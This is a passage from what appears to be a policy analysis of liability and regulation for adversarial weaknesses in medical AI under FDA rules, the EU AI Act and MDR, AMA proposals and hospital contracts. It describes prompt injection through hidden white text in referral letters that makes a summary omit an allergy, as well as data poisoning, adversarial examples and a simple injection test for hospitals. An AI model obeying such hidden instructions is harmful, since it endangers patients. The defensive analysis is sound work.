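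Device companies have generally resisted new duties. AdvaMed, their trade association, told the FDA in the earlier consultation that existing quality rules provide "robust mechanisms" for checking devices after sale, MedTech Dive reports. It warned that duplicate or prescriptive monitoring requirements could harm safety and innovation. AdvaMed has also opposed using outside quality-assurance laboratories to oversee generative AI, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach*. It argued that the laboratories would repeat much of the FDA's work and might lack the context to judge a product properly.

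AdvaMed's objection to laboratories is weaker for adversarial testing than for clinical evaluation. A laboratory that attacks many products would develop skills that a small developer can't afford, and it would duplicate the FDA's work only if the FDA were already attacking devices itself. AdvaMed's point about context is fair, because testers who don't know how a clinic uses a product may spend time on attacks that could never reach that product.

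Physicians also differ on regulation. The AMA calls for oversight in proportion to risk, while radiologists earlier asked for new routes to market for generative devices. Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over a device that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. US states license doctors, so a federal exam modelled on medical licensing could raise questions about how the states and the federal government divide authority.

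### What the FDA finds for itself

Under the February guidance, the manufacturer builds the threat model, runs or commissions the tests and writes the report, and the FDA judges whether the evidence is adequate. A reviewer can notice that the developer of an image classifier never tested it on adversarial examples, and ask why. This helps catch careless applicants, but it won't reveal a weakness the developer missed by testing with the wrong attack, or one that nobody discovered until after the product was on sale.

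The FDA sees even less after a device is released. It asks manufacturers to track what share of known flaws they have patched, how long each patch took, and how long it took to reach devices in use, "to the extent known". The FDA could use these figures to check whether a company finishes its repairs, but it asks for them only in new applications and in the annual reports it requires for devices approved through its strictest route. Devices cleared through the 510(k) process don't require these annual reports, so the FDA may not see the figures until the company next applies for something. In the pacemaker case, outside researchers found the flaws and the FDA confirmed them later.

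The FDA does have one advantage over everyone else, since it sees applications from competing companies. Suppose a researcher reports that a noise pattern like the one Wang and colleagues made works on a foundation model used in several pathology products. The researcher probably can't tell which products use the model, and the supplier may not know which of its customers make devices. If the developers had cited the supplier's master file in their applications, the FDA could look up the affected devices and contact every maker the same day.

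## The EU's division of duties between provider and deployer

In the European Union, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) gives separate duties to the company that develops a medical AI system (the "provider"), the hospital that uses it (the "deployer") and the companies that supply its parts. The Act's main duties for AI in medical devices don't apply until 2 August 2028. Until then, developers mainly have to follow the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017.

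### How a medical product becomes high-risk

Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The MDR is one of the listed laws, and its outside assessors are notified bodies, which are private organisations that national authorities have approved to certify devices.

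The MDR sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and any device in class IIa or above needs assessment by a notified body. A classifier that detects pneumonia on X-rays therefore meets both conditions. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), an explainer for manufacturers, notes that high-risk status under the AI Act does not change a product's MDR class.

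The tool that summarises referral letters may fall outside both laws, as it may fall outside US device law. If its developer sells it as an administrative aid with no medical purpose, it is not a device. The Act also lists high-risk uses in Annex III, but the only clearly clinical one is emergency triage.

### What the developer must do

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, this includes protection against poisoned data and models, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices recommends protection against similar threats but doesn't require it. Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection, but a letter with hidden instructions fits its description of adversarial examples as inputs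 designed to cause a model to make a mistake.

The Act requires these measures only "where appropriate" and sets no pass mark. The developer of a product like the adversarially trained kidney classifier could argue that its resistance to attack is appropriate, while a notified body might object that Wang and colleagues have since used a much stronger attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and offers its analysis as a basis for standards and benchmarks.

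The cybersecurity paragraph also covers only attacks by "unauthorised third parties". The dermatologist who alters a picture to get a mole removal paid for is a customer authorised to submit pictures. The developer might still have to address this fraud under Article 9, on risk management, which covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Article 9 also requires the developer to test before sale, against measures and thresholds fixed in advance, and to keep the risk assessment up to date afterwards. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the developer tested. A hospital could then use the instructions to compare two products, which it can rarely do with the public summaries of American devices, but the comparison would be of little use if each developer had chosen a different attack.

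Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale. Under Article 20, a developer with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the hospitals that use it. A researcher's report of a working attack could well be such a reason, but neither the Act nor the MDR requires the developer to have a procedure for coordinated disclosure. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires one for most connected products, but it exempts medical devices.

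The MDR already requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to tell customers what network protection the software needs. Manufacturers must also protect devices "as far as possible" against unauthorised access that could stop them working as intended. This wording fits attacks on pacemakers better than attacks on a model that reads letters, because an attacker can post a letter to a hospital without unauthorised access. The MDR's general duty to control foreseeable risks is broader, so a notified body could ask about adversarial examples today, although nothing in the text prompts it to.

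### What the hospital must do

Article 26 requires hospitals to follow the instructions for use and monitor the system as those instructions describe, but not to attack it themselves. They must give human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Where they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative. If a hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger patients, it must stop using it and tell the developer and the authorities.

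This matches what a hospital can see, but a successful attack may look like an ordinary mistake. The hospital must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If poisoning takes 6 to 12 months to detect, as projected earlier, a hospital that keeps logs for only six months might delete the evidence before the poisoning is detected.

The developer also writes the instructions that Article 26 requires the hospital to follow, so an instruction to check every summary against the original letter would become a legal duty. Article 9 limits how much work the developer can pass on this way, because the developer must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. A filter for invisible text is clearly feasible, so the developer could not just tell doctors to look out for such text.

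The Act's article on AI literacy has made staff training a legal matter since February 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July and weakened this article. Developers and hospitals must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

### Component suppliers and makers of general models

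Under Article 25(4), a developer and any company that supplies part of a high-risk system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the developer needs to comply. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of parts and allowed fines for breaking the rule. This puts a developer that rents a language model in a stronger position than it would have under the FDA's idea of a confidential file that suppliers may choose to submit. But the Act leaves the terms to the parties, and a small medical company may have little influence over a large supplier.

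Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence don't need such an agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. That leaves a gap for pathology, where developers often build on open foundation models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the main test for a general-purpose model is whether it took more than $10^{23}$ calculations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. An open model that only turns tissue slides into numerical features would probably not qualify, so its supplier would owe the developers of medical products nothing under this article if a noise pattern disrupted it.

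Makers of the largest general-purpose models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Article 55 requires the makers of these models to conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties have applied since August 2025, three years before those for medical devices.

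But the testing is aimed at Union-wide dangers. The code of practice that suppliers can follow focuses on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A supplier could test thoroughly for all of these without finding that a line of white text can remove an allergy from a summary, so the developer of the summarising product still has to look for that flaw.

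Many models that a hospital could run itself fall below the threshold anyway. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, trained on two trillion tokens, this gives about $8.4 \times 10^{23}$, a twelfth of the threshold.

### What the notified body checks

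For medical devices, the same notified body checks compliance with the MDR and the AI Act in one procedure. It examines the developer's technical documents and quality management, and can get full access to the training and test data if needed. If the body isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, it can demand more evidence or further tests, and under Annex VII it must carry out adequate tests itself. If the training data broke the rules, the developer must retrain the model before applying again.

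A notified body reviews reports of adversarial attacks far more often than it runs attacks itself, but it can't approve a product based on tests it considers inadequate. How well this works depends largely on whether its staff can recognize inadequate tests. An assessor who has never heard of projected gradient descent may accept a report that omits it.

The notified body may examine the trained model and its weights only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Testing without the weights can make a model look safer than it is, because attacks that use the weights generally do more damage.

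The Omnibus also sorts assessors by the kind of AI they are competent to judge, with separate codes for images, text and generative AI, among others. An assessor approved for image classifiers would need another code to assess a device built on a language model. None of the codes covers skill in attacking models.

Notified bodies that already certify devices may assess AI under their existing approval if their independence and competence have been checked. They must apply for approval under the AI Act within 18 months of the Omnibus entering into force. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the date of entry into force as 27 July 2026, so the deadline falls in late January 2028, about six months before the device duties begin. DNV, one of these bodies, told Medical Device Network that capacity was "already stretched" under the device rules.

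### A hospital that retrains what it bought

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a hospital buys a certified X-ray classifier, including its weights. The developer used adversarial training, and the classifier gets 90 per cent of ordinary films right and 80 per cent of attacked ones. The hospital's new scanner produces slightly different pictures, so the hospital fine-tunes the model on 5,000 of its own films using ordinary training. Accuracy on ordinary films rises to 93 per cent, but accuracy under attack falls to 35 per cent. The hospital measures only accuracy on ordinary films, so it sees only the improvement.

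Under Article 25, a hospital that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider. The Act defines this as a change that the original developer did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The intended purpose here is the same, so whether the hospital becomes the provider depends on what the developer planned for and whether the classifier still meets Article 15.

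| Situation, once the duties apply | Who must look for the weakness | Who must repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer planned for this tuning, and the notified body assessed it | The developer | The developer |
| Nobody planned for it, but resistance to attack is still "appropriate" | Nobody has a clear duty to test the changed model | Nobody |
| Nobody planned for it, and resistance is no longer "appropriate" | The hospital, as the new provider | The hospital, with the developer's help |
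| The hospital counts as having made its own device for use in-house | The hospital, under the MDR | The hospital |

The two middle rows create a circular problem. The hospital has to test the model for attacks only if it is the provider, but it can't tell whether it has become the provider until someone tests the model. A fall from 80 to 35 per cent would probably count as affecting compliance, but with no agreed threshold, a fall to 70 per cent might or might not count. If the instructions told the hospital not to retrain the model, it may have broken Article 26 in any case.

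If the hospital becomes the provider, it takes on all the developer's duties, including a new assessment by a notified body. The original developer is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system", though it remains responsible for the copies that other hospitals haven't modified. Under the Omnibus, the original developer must give the hospital the technical documents, the model's known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing and validation, but it doesn't have to repair the hospital's version. The hospital could do that by repeating the tuning with adversarial examples or, much more cheaply, by going back to the version it bought.

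The hospital gains a right to the developer's help only when it becomes the provider, but it needs that help earlier, to find out whether it has become the provider. An initial provider also owes no help if it clearly specified that its system was "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The classifier was high-risk from the start, so this exception probably doesn't protect a developer that only banned retraining, though the developer could argue that it should.

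The Act is also unclear about weaknesses that were in the model before the hospital altered it. The developer must repair them for its other customers. In the altered copy, the hospital must repair them, and the developer must share what it knows. The Act does not specify how long after the sale this duty to share lasts, or whether it covers attacks that the developer discovers two years later.

The MDR already applies, and it is clearer in one respect. Anyone who modifies a device so that compliance "may be affected" takes on the manufacturer's duties, so the hospital can't wait for proof that the tuning did harm. But the MDR also lets hospitals make devices for their own use without a notified body if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs and certain other conditions are met. A hospital that relied on this exemption could argue that its classifier no longer needs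 an outside assessment, is therefore no longer high-risk, and so falls outside Article 25. However, it would have trouble showing that no suitable product existed, because it had just bought one.

Suppose instead that the hospital tunes a general-purpose language model. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an article by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Act itself doesn't settle who must comply after such a change. Under the Commission's guidelines, whoever makes the change becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the tuning takes more than a third of the computation used for the original training. By the formula above, a hospital would have to tune LLaMA 2 on about 670 billion tokens to reach this threshold. A million letters of 1,000 tokens each come to only one billion. Hospitals will almost never reach the threshold, even though tuning on a few thousand examples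 can be enough to weaken a model's defences.

A contract could avoid most of this. The developer already has the adversarial examples and the programs for running them, so it could test every tuned copy before the hospital uses it, for a fee agreed at sale. The developer could also include tuning in its original assessment, with limits on how far resistance to attack may fall. The hospital would remain a deployer as long as it stayed within those limits.

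### The law in December 2026

The high-risk duties for medical devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027. The Omnibus moved that date to 2 August 2028 and set 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. An emergency triage tool that is also a medical device falls into both groups. The Omnibus specifies that such a product follows the device assessment procedure, but not which date applies.

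The Omnibus also clarified that a developer that lawfully sells one unit before August 2028 can go on selling the same model indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it makes no significant change to the design. A developer that launched a classifier in July 2028 could therefore still sell it to new hospitals in 2033 without ever having complied with Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but the Omnibus does not specify whether a publicly run hospital counts as a public authority.

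This rule may discourage repairs. If a developer replaced a convolutional network with a transformer to make an old product harder to attack, that would almost certainly count as a design change, and the developer would have to meet every requirement at once. Adversarial training changes the weights but not the structure, so it might not count as a design change. A cautious developer might add a filter or do nothing. A better rule would exempt changes made solely to improve security, as the FDA partly does.

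In December 2025 the Commission proposed going much further, with a revision of the device rules that would have moved them from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B, so the Commission would only have had to take them into account when writing detailed rules for devices. Parliament and the Council rejected the move in May 2026, according to *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, a summary by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, and only machinery changed sections in the final Omnibus.

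Under a compromise, the Commission must identify by 2 August 2027 which requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the Act can be limited because device law gives at least as much protection. Limiting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 should be hard to justify, since the MDR has nothing specific about adversarial examples or poisoned data. Article 26, which covers the hospital's duties, is outside this range, so those duties will stay the same even if the developer's are reduced.

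The rest of the device revision is still going through Parliament. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's text. Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), and the Council also has to agree.

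Even with devices in Section A, the revision could exempt many of them from the Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission's text would generally put medical software in class I, with higher classes for particular situations. Class I software needs no notified body, so it would fail the second condition in Article 6(1), would not be high-risk, and its developer would not have to meet Article 15. Gleiss Lutz doubts that the change would be so large, because even software used in "non-serious situations" might still fall into class IIa.

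Other parts of the proposal would strengthen security in some ways and weaken it in others. Manufacturers would have to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and cybersecurity would become an explicit requirement for devices. But certificates would no longer expire after at most five years, which would remove a fixed occasion for testing old products against new attacks. Notified bodies would instead carry out periodic reviews, which could serve the same purpose if they included such tests. Hospitals could also transfer devices they had made to other institutions where this served public health, so a weakness introduced by one hospital's tuning could spread.

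The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (June 2025) is the official question-and-answer guidance on applying the AI Act and the MDR together. OpenRegulatory explains that manufacturers can build the AI Act's controls into the quality system, documents and monitoring they already have for the MDR, provided they meet both sets of requirements. The guidance predates the Omnibus, and the Commission must publish further guidelines by 1 August 2027 on avoiding duplicate work.

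The largest gap is in technical standards. A developer that follows a harmonised standard, one written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. The Omnibus gives late standards as one reason for the delay. It also tells the Commission to request standards that would let companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together. Until a standard covers resistance to attack, each developer has to justify to its notified body what level of resistance it considers "appropriate".

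### Whether the delay was worth it

The practical case for delay is that developers had no standards to follow, many countries had not set up their authorities, and notified bodies were short of capacity. Enforcing the duties on time might have left safe products waiting for an assessor. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* argues for simplification on the related ground that complying with two laws at once would complicate regulation and keep products off the market for longer. According to RAPS, a strategist at the notified body TÜV SÜD considered the extra year the most important part of the proposed changes for medical AI.

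Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus changed little except the dates. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry finds the EU's wider deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far.

The argument against delay is stronger for adversarial weaknesses than for most of what the Act covers. If the duties are postponed by a year, every product launched in that year can stay exempt for as long as its design is kept. Much of the testing could also start now. A developer needs a standard to know which score is good enough, but it can already run a well-known attack on its own classifier and learn whether the score is close to zero.

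The lawmakers' own reasoning in the Omnibus counts against taking devices out of the Act. They describe the Act as dealing with risks particular to AI, including attacks by third parties, and as adding to product laws without duplicating them. That is accurate for the current MDR. A manufacturer that files the same risk assessment twice can fairly complain about the paperwork, but the Commission can remove the second filing and keep the only binding rule that names these attacks.

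## What hospitals can do, and the American Medical Association's 2026 division

European law lists a hospital's duties when it uses a high-risk AI system. In the United States, contracts, courts and professional bodies determine most of those duties. On 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, published an issue brief proposing how to divide responsibility for harm from clinical AI.

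The AMA gives separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. Its main reason is that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they don't control much of its development and deployment, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's brief also criticises indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. A developer whose customers have promised to cover its losses has much less reason to look for weaknesses.

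Two weeks later, according to *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), the AMA asked for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. A hospital, insurer or vendor that requires the use of a particular product would be responsible for any harmful errors that result.

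The AMA presents its framework as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation, but the AMA also represents physicians, whom patients would otherwise sue. Its members have a growing stake in the matter, since 81 per cent of physicians now use AI at work, according to an AMA survey covered by Pennic (2026) in *AMA Survey*.

The argument from control is still a good one for deliberate attacks. One of the AMA's examples is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may be unable to check. A summary that leaves out an allergy because of a hidden instruction would look just as plausible.

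The proposed shield has two weak points. Relying on a summary is the intended use of the product, so the shield would protect a physician who relied on a tampered one even if the original letter was one click away and the software had displayed a warning. A narrower law could hold physicians liable only if they ignored a sign of trouble. The shield also depends on the hospital "requiring" the tool, so a hospital could leave physicians unprotected by calling a summarising tool optional and then scheduling so many appointments that nobody has time to read the letters.

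A three-way division also leaves unclear where the foundation-model supplier fits. If "developers" includes suppliers, the medical company and the supplier still have to divide the developers' share between them.

The AMA had already taken a position on security. Its 2023 principles, as the AMA summarises them, make both developers and health organisations responsible for safeguarding patients' information, and treat protection against cyberattacks as crucial to an AI system's safety. In a later policy document, *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, the AMA went further, calling for strong protection against manipulated inputs. It wants whoever develops or deploys a system to watch for unusual outputs, and users to learn how to report them. This makes hospitals responsible for some of the monitoring, which they can do only if they have the staff.

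### How many hospitals test what they buy

In *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (2025), Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65 per cent used predictive models, such as programs that estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate. Of those, 61 per cent had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44 per cent had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models.

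The survey was done before most hospitals used language models, so the percentages may have changed. The pattern is less likely to have disappeared, because testing takes analysts and data that small independent hospitals often lack.

Neither percentage measures testing for attacks. To test accuracy or bias, a hospital runs the model on ordinary records and compares its answers with what happened to the patients, without anyone trying to make the model fail. A hospital could do both tests carefully and still approve a poisoned model like those of Alber and colleagues.

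Small hospitals also have too few cases for a precise test of accuracy. Suppose a hospital takes 2,000 chest X-rays a year and 1 per cent of them show a collapsed lung. If a classifier finds 18 of those 20 cases, its measured detection rate is 90 per cent. The rough margin of error on a rate $p$ measured on $n$ cases is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which here is 13 percentage points either way. Ten such hospitals that pooled a year's cases would have 200 and a margin of about 4 points.

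Much attack testing doesn't depend on a hospital's own patients, so one competent team could test a given version of a model on behalf of every customer that uses it. Hospitals still need to check accuracy locally, because a model may do worse with a particular scanner or population. So a hospital with one analyst should probably spend that person's time on accuracy and get attack test results from somebody else.

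Hospitals can do one part of attack testing locally, by checking whether a malicious file can reach the model. A hospital could create a fictitious patient in a test copy of its system and send in a letter with a line of white text telling the model to include a nonsense word in its summary. If the word appears, hidden instructions can reach the model, but its absence shows only that this one trick failed. The test takes an afternoon and needs no knowledge of machine learning, though the licence may require the developer's permission.

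### What only the hospital can do

The hospital decides who may add images to its archive, edit records and send in files from outside. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, already requires American hospitals to control access to electronic patient data, log activity and guard against improper alteration. These controls protect less against an insider who has a good reason to be in the archive. Logs help investigators identify an insider who has altered images, provided that nobody who can alter the images can also alter the logs.

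AI agents need tighter limits than people, because they can act quickly and on instructions that no employee gave. The simplest mistake is to let an agent work through a doctor's account. The agent then has all of the doctor's permissions, and nobody reading the log can tell its actions from the doctor's.

For example, an agent that drafts discharge letters needs to read one patient's record and save a draft. It doesn't need to open other records, change prescriptions or send email. If the hospital gives its account only the permissions it needs, a hidden instruction to send the record to an outside address fails, even if the agent tries to send it. As in Kearns's redesign, such limits don't keep false content out of the draft, so a person still has to approve it.

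Approval works only if requests for it are rare enough for people to take seriously. A nurse who has to confirm 300 actions a day, nearly all of them harmless, will soon confirm them without reading. Hospitals can require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a prescription to a pharmacy, and let the agent save drafts without it.

Hospitals also know who sent each document, and can use this to find attacks that overall averages would hide. If the 20 tampered letters in the earlier example all came from one sender who sent 40, half of that sender's summaries would be wrong. A program could compare the allergies in each summary with those in the hospital's own records and count the mismatches by sender. It would miss errors in summaries for new patients, who have no earlier record, and attacks spread across many senders.

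Staff who suspect an attack may need to work without the AI, which gets harder as a department reorganises around it. Suppose a radiology department reads 400 films a day with AI and could read only 300 without it. If it switches the AI off for 15 working days, it builds up a backlog of 1,500 films. The department can decide beforehand which films to read first and where to find extra readers. A hospital that has never practised working without the AI may keep a suspect system running because switching it off looks worse.

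The hospital's last job is to report what happened. Under FDA rules, American hospitals must tell both the agency and the manufacturer about any death that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown. Both kinds of report are due within ten working days. Hospitals don't have to report a malfunction that injured nobody, so if a doctor notices the missing allergy in time, other hospitals may never hear about the letter.

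The reporting rules don't cover software that isn't a device, such as AI transcription tools that turn a consultation into a clinical note. Gerke (2025) writes in *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence for Clinicians, Hospitals* that the work of keeping these tools safe falls to others.

### What the contract has to supply

On its own, a hospital can't retrain a rented model, inspect its training data or know that a researcher has reported a flaw to the developer, but it can ask for help with all three before signing the contract.

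| Term | What the hospital should ask for | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The attacks tried, the access testers had, the success rates and the model version | The developer may have chosen easy attacks |
| Notice of flaws | A warning within days of confirmation, including flaws in the supplier's model | The supplier may not tell the developer |
| Time limits | A temporary safeguard first, then a validated repair | Retraining may take months |
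| Changes to the model | Notice before an update, with new test results | The supplier may control the date |
| Indemnity | Payment for harm from weaknesses that the developer controls | Caps on payment, or a developer with no money |

A contract could set separate deadlines for each stage of a repair, since a single deadline would suit few weaknesses in a model. The developer could have five days to tell hospitals how to limit the danger, 30 days to add a filter and four months to deliver a retrained model. Within the first five days, it might tell hospitals to stop summarising letters from unknown senders, which they could do themselves while waiting for the repairs.

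An indemnity can be worth far less than it appears, because software contracts commonly limit the seller's liability, often to about a year's fees. Suppose a hospital pays $60,000 a year for a product, and a court orders it to pay an injured patient $2 million. With a cap of one year's fees, the developer reimburses $60,000 and the hospital bears the other $1.94 million. The developer would then have little financial reason to spend $200,000 on a search for flaws. The AMA's call for compulsory insurance addresses a separate problem, that of a developer that accepts liability but can't pay. The insurance would have to cover deliberate attacks, or patients injured by them could still face a developer that can't pay.

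Hospitals should also keep the right to disclose flaws. Since 2019, AMA policy has opposed paying for AI systems whose contracts stop users from disclosing malfunctions or patient harm, and it would make the party that enforces such a clause liable for the harm. This is one of the AMA's most useful ideas for addressing adversarial vulnerabilities, because a hospital that discovers a working attack may be the only one able to warn the others.

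Individual hospitals have little bargaining power. In the 2023 survey, 79 per cent of the hospitals with predictive models got them from the company that supplied their electronic records. A rural hospital won't replace its whole records system just because the seller refuses to promise to notify it of flaws. Many American hospitals already buy supplies through purchasing groups, which negotiate for hundreds of members. Such a group could insist on the same terms for all its members, and the developer would have to produce only one set of test results.

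Physicians have their own reason to want these terms. The AMA warns in *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* that relying on a tool whose developer is not transparent will probably increase a physician's risk of liability.

### Who pays when an attacker caused the harm

American courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so lawyers mostly reason from older rules. A physician is liable for negligence, meaning care below the standard of a reasonable colleague. A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, such as failing to maintain equipment. A developer may be liable for a defective design or an inadequate warning, though states differ on whether software counts as a product.

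Federal law blocks many such claims against makers of devices that the FDA approved through its strictest route. It generally gives much less protection to makers of devices cleared through the 510(k) process, which most AI devices use.

A licence can also protect the developer. Bettelheim and Owens describe an Alabama lawsuit over a death after the use of a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts follow that reasoning, a developer could avoid liability for a weakness it knew about by stating in its licence that the physician decides. The AMA's proposals would make that much harder.

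When an attacker is involved, each defendant can also argue that someone else's crime caused the injury. This argument has limited force under the traditional American rule, because a crime doesn't excuse a defendant who was negligent in failing to guard against that kind of crime. For example, a landlord who leaves a building's front door broken may be liable for a burglary if the door needed a lock to prevent burglary.

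In the case of the referral letter, the patient's lawyer would argue that hidden text was a foreseeable danger. That would have been difficult to show in 2019, but by the end of 2026 researchers had published several medical studies of prompt injection, and the FDA had named it in a discussion paper. A developer that never tested for it would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. The physician has a stronger defence if the summary gave no hint of tampering, but a court might still find that a reasonable doctor asks about allergies before prescribing penicillin.

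Whether the hospital was at fault would depend largely on what it knew. It would look negligent if the developer had warned it about hidden text and supplied a filter that it never installed. Without a warning, the hospital would look much more like another victim.

This emphasis on knowledge can discourage testing. A hospital that tests a product, finds a weakness and keeps using the product creates evidence against itself, while one that never tests has no such record. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 partly addresses this problem. Hospitals can report safety problems to an approved patient safety organisation, and the law generally keeps those reports out of lawsuits. It doesn't protect the original medical record, so a patient could still prove what happened.

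Proof would often be the hardest part. The patient would need the original letter, the model's version and the summary the doctor saw. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that accountability depends on how to prove fault in an opaque model and what to do when damage appears only after deployment. He also thinks it is wrong to hold only the end user responsible. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA took the same view in an interview with TechNation, noting that the physician is often not the one who builds, installs or buys a system.

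### Sharing the work among hospitals

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. For data security, the guidance recommends access controls, encryption, regular security assessments and an incident response plan.

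Most of these recommendations protect the data and systems around a model. A hospital could adopt all of them and still have a classifier that fails on an adversarial example. Confidential reporting is probably the most promising element for finding attacks. One odd summary looks like an ordinary mistake, but an organisation that receives the same odd summary from 12 hospitals can see that they are connected. The hospitals would have to include the model version and the original file, since investigators can learn very little from "the AI missed an allergy" alone.

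The AMA also offers a governance toolkit, described in Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*. It guides organisations from executive accountability to vendor evaluation and staff preparation, with worksheets and sample policies. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) says the October brief builds on earlier guidance of this kind for organisations.

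Some testing is also becoming easier to share. In 2024, Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record systems in the United States, released free software that lets hospitals measure how predictive models perform on their own patients without each having to write the analysis itself. The software checks accuracy and differences between groups of patients, so hospitals would need another tool to test for attacks.

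One objection to voluntary guidance is that the hospitals best able to follow it need it least. A large teaching hospital can turn a sample policy into a working committee within weeks, while a 25-bed hospital with two IT staff may fill in the same worksheet and change nothing. In the 2023 survey, hospitals with more money were already more likely to test. Guidance could make matters worse for poorer hospitals if developers cited it as proof that hospitals had accepted the work.

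Its defenders can reply that a mandate wouldn't create staff either. If small hospitals had to run adversarial tests, many would pay a consultant for a certificate or give up useful AI tools. Voluntary guidance is also easier to correct when attacks change. The Joint Commission could later add the parts that work to its accreditation standards, which hospitals have strong reasons to meet because accreditation helps them qualify for Medicare payments. But many small rural hospitals qualify through state inspectors instead, so the new standards wouldn't reach some of the hospitals that most need help.

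The reply is convincing about testing the model, which small hospitals shouldn't each be doing themselves. It is less convincing about accounts, senders and logs, because someone has to set these up at every hospital. Developers could take over much of that work by choosing safe default settings. By default, a summarising product could exclude letters from unknown senders, and an agent could read records but not change them. A hospital with two IT staff would then have reasonable protection from the first day, and would have to deliberately change the settings to remove it.
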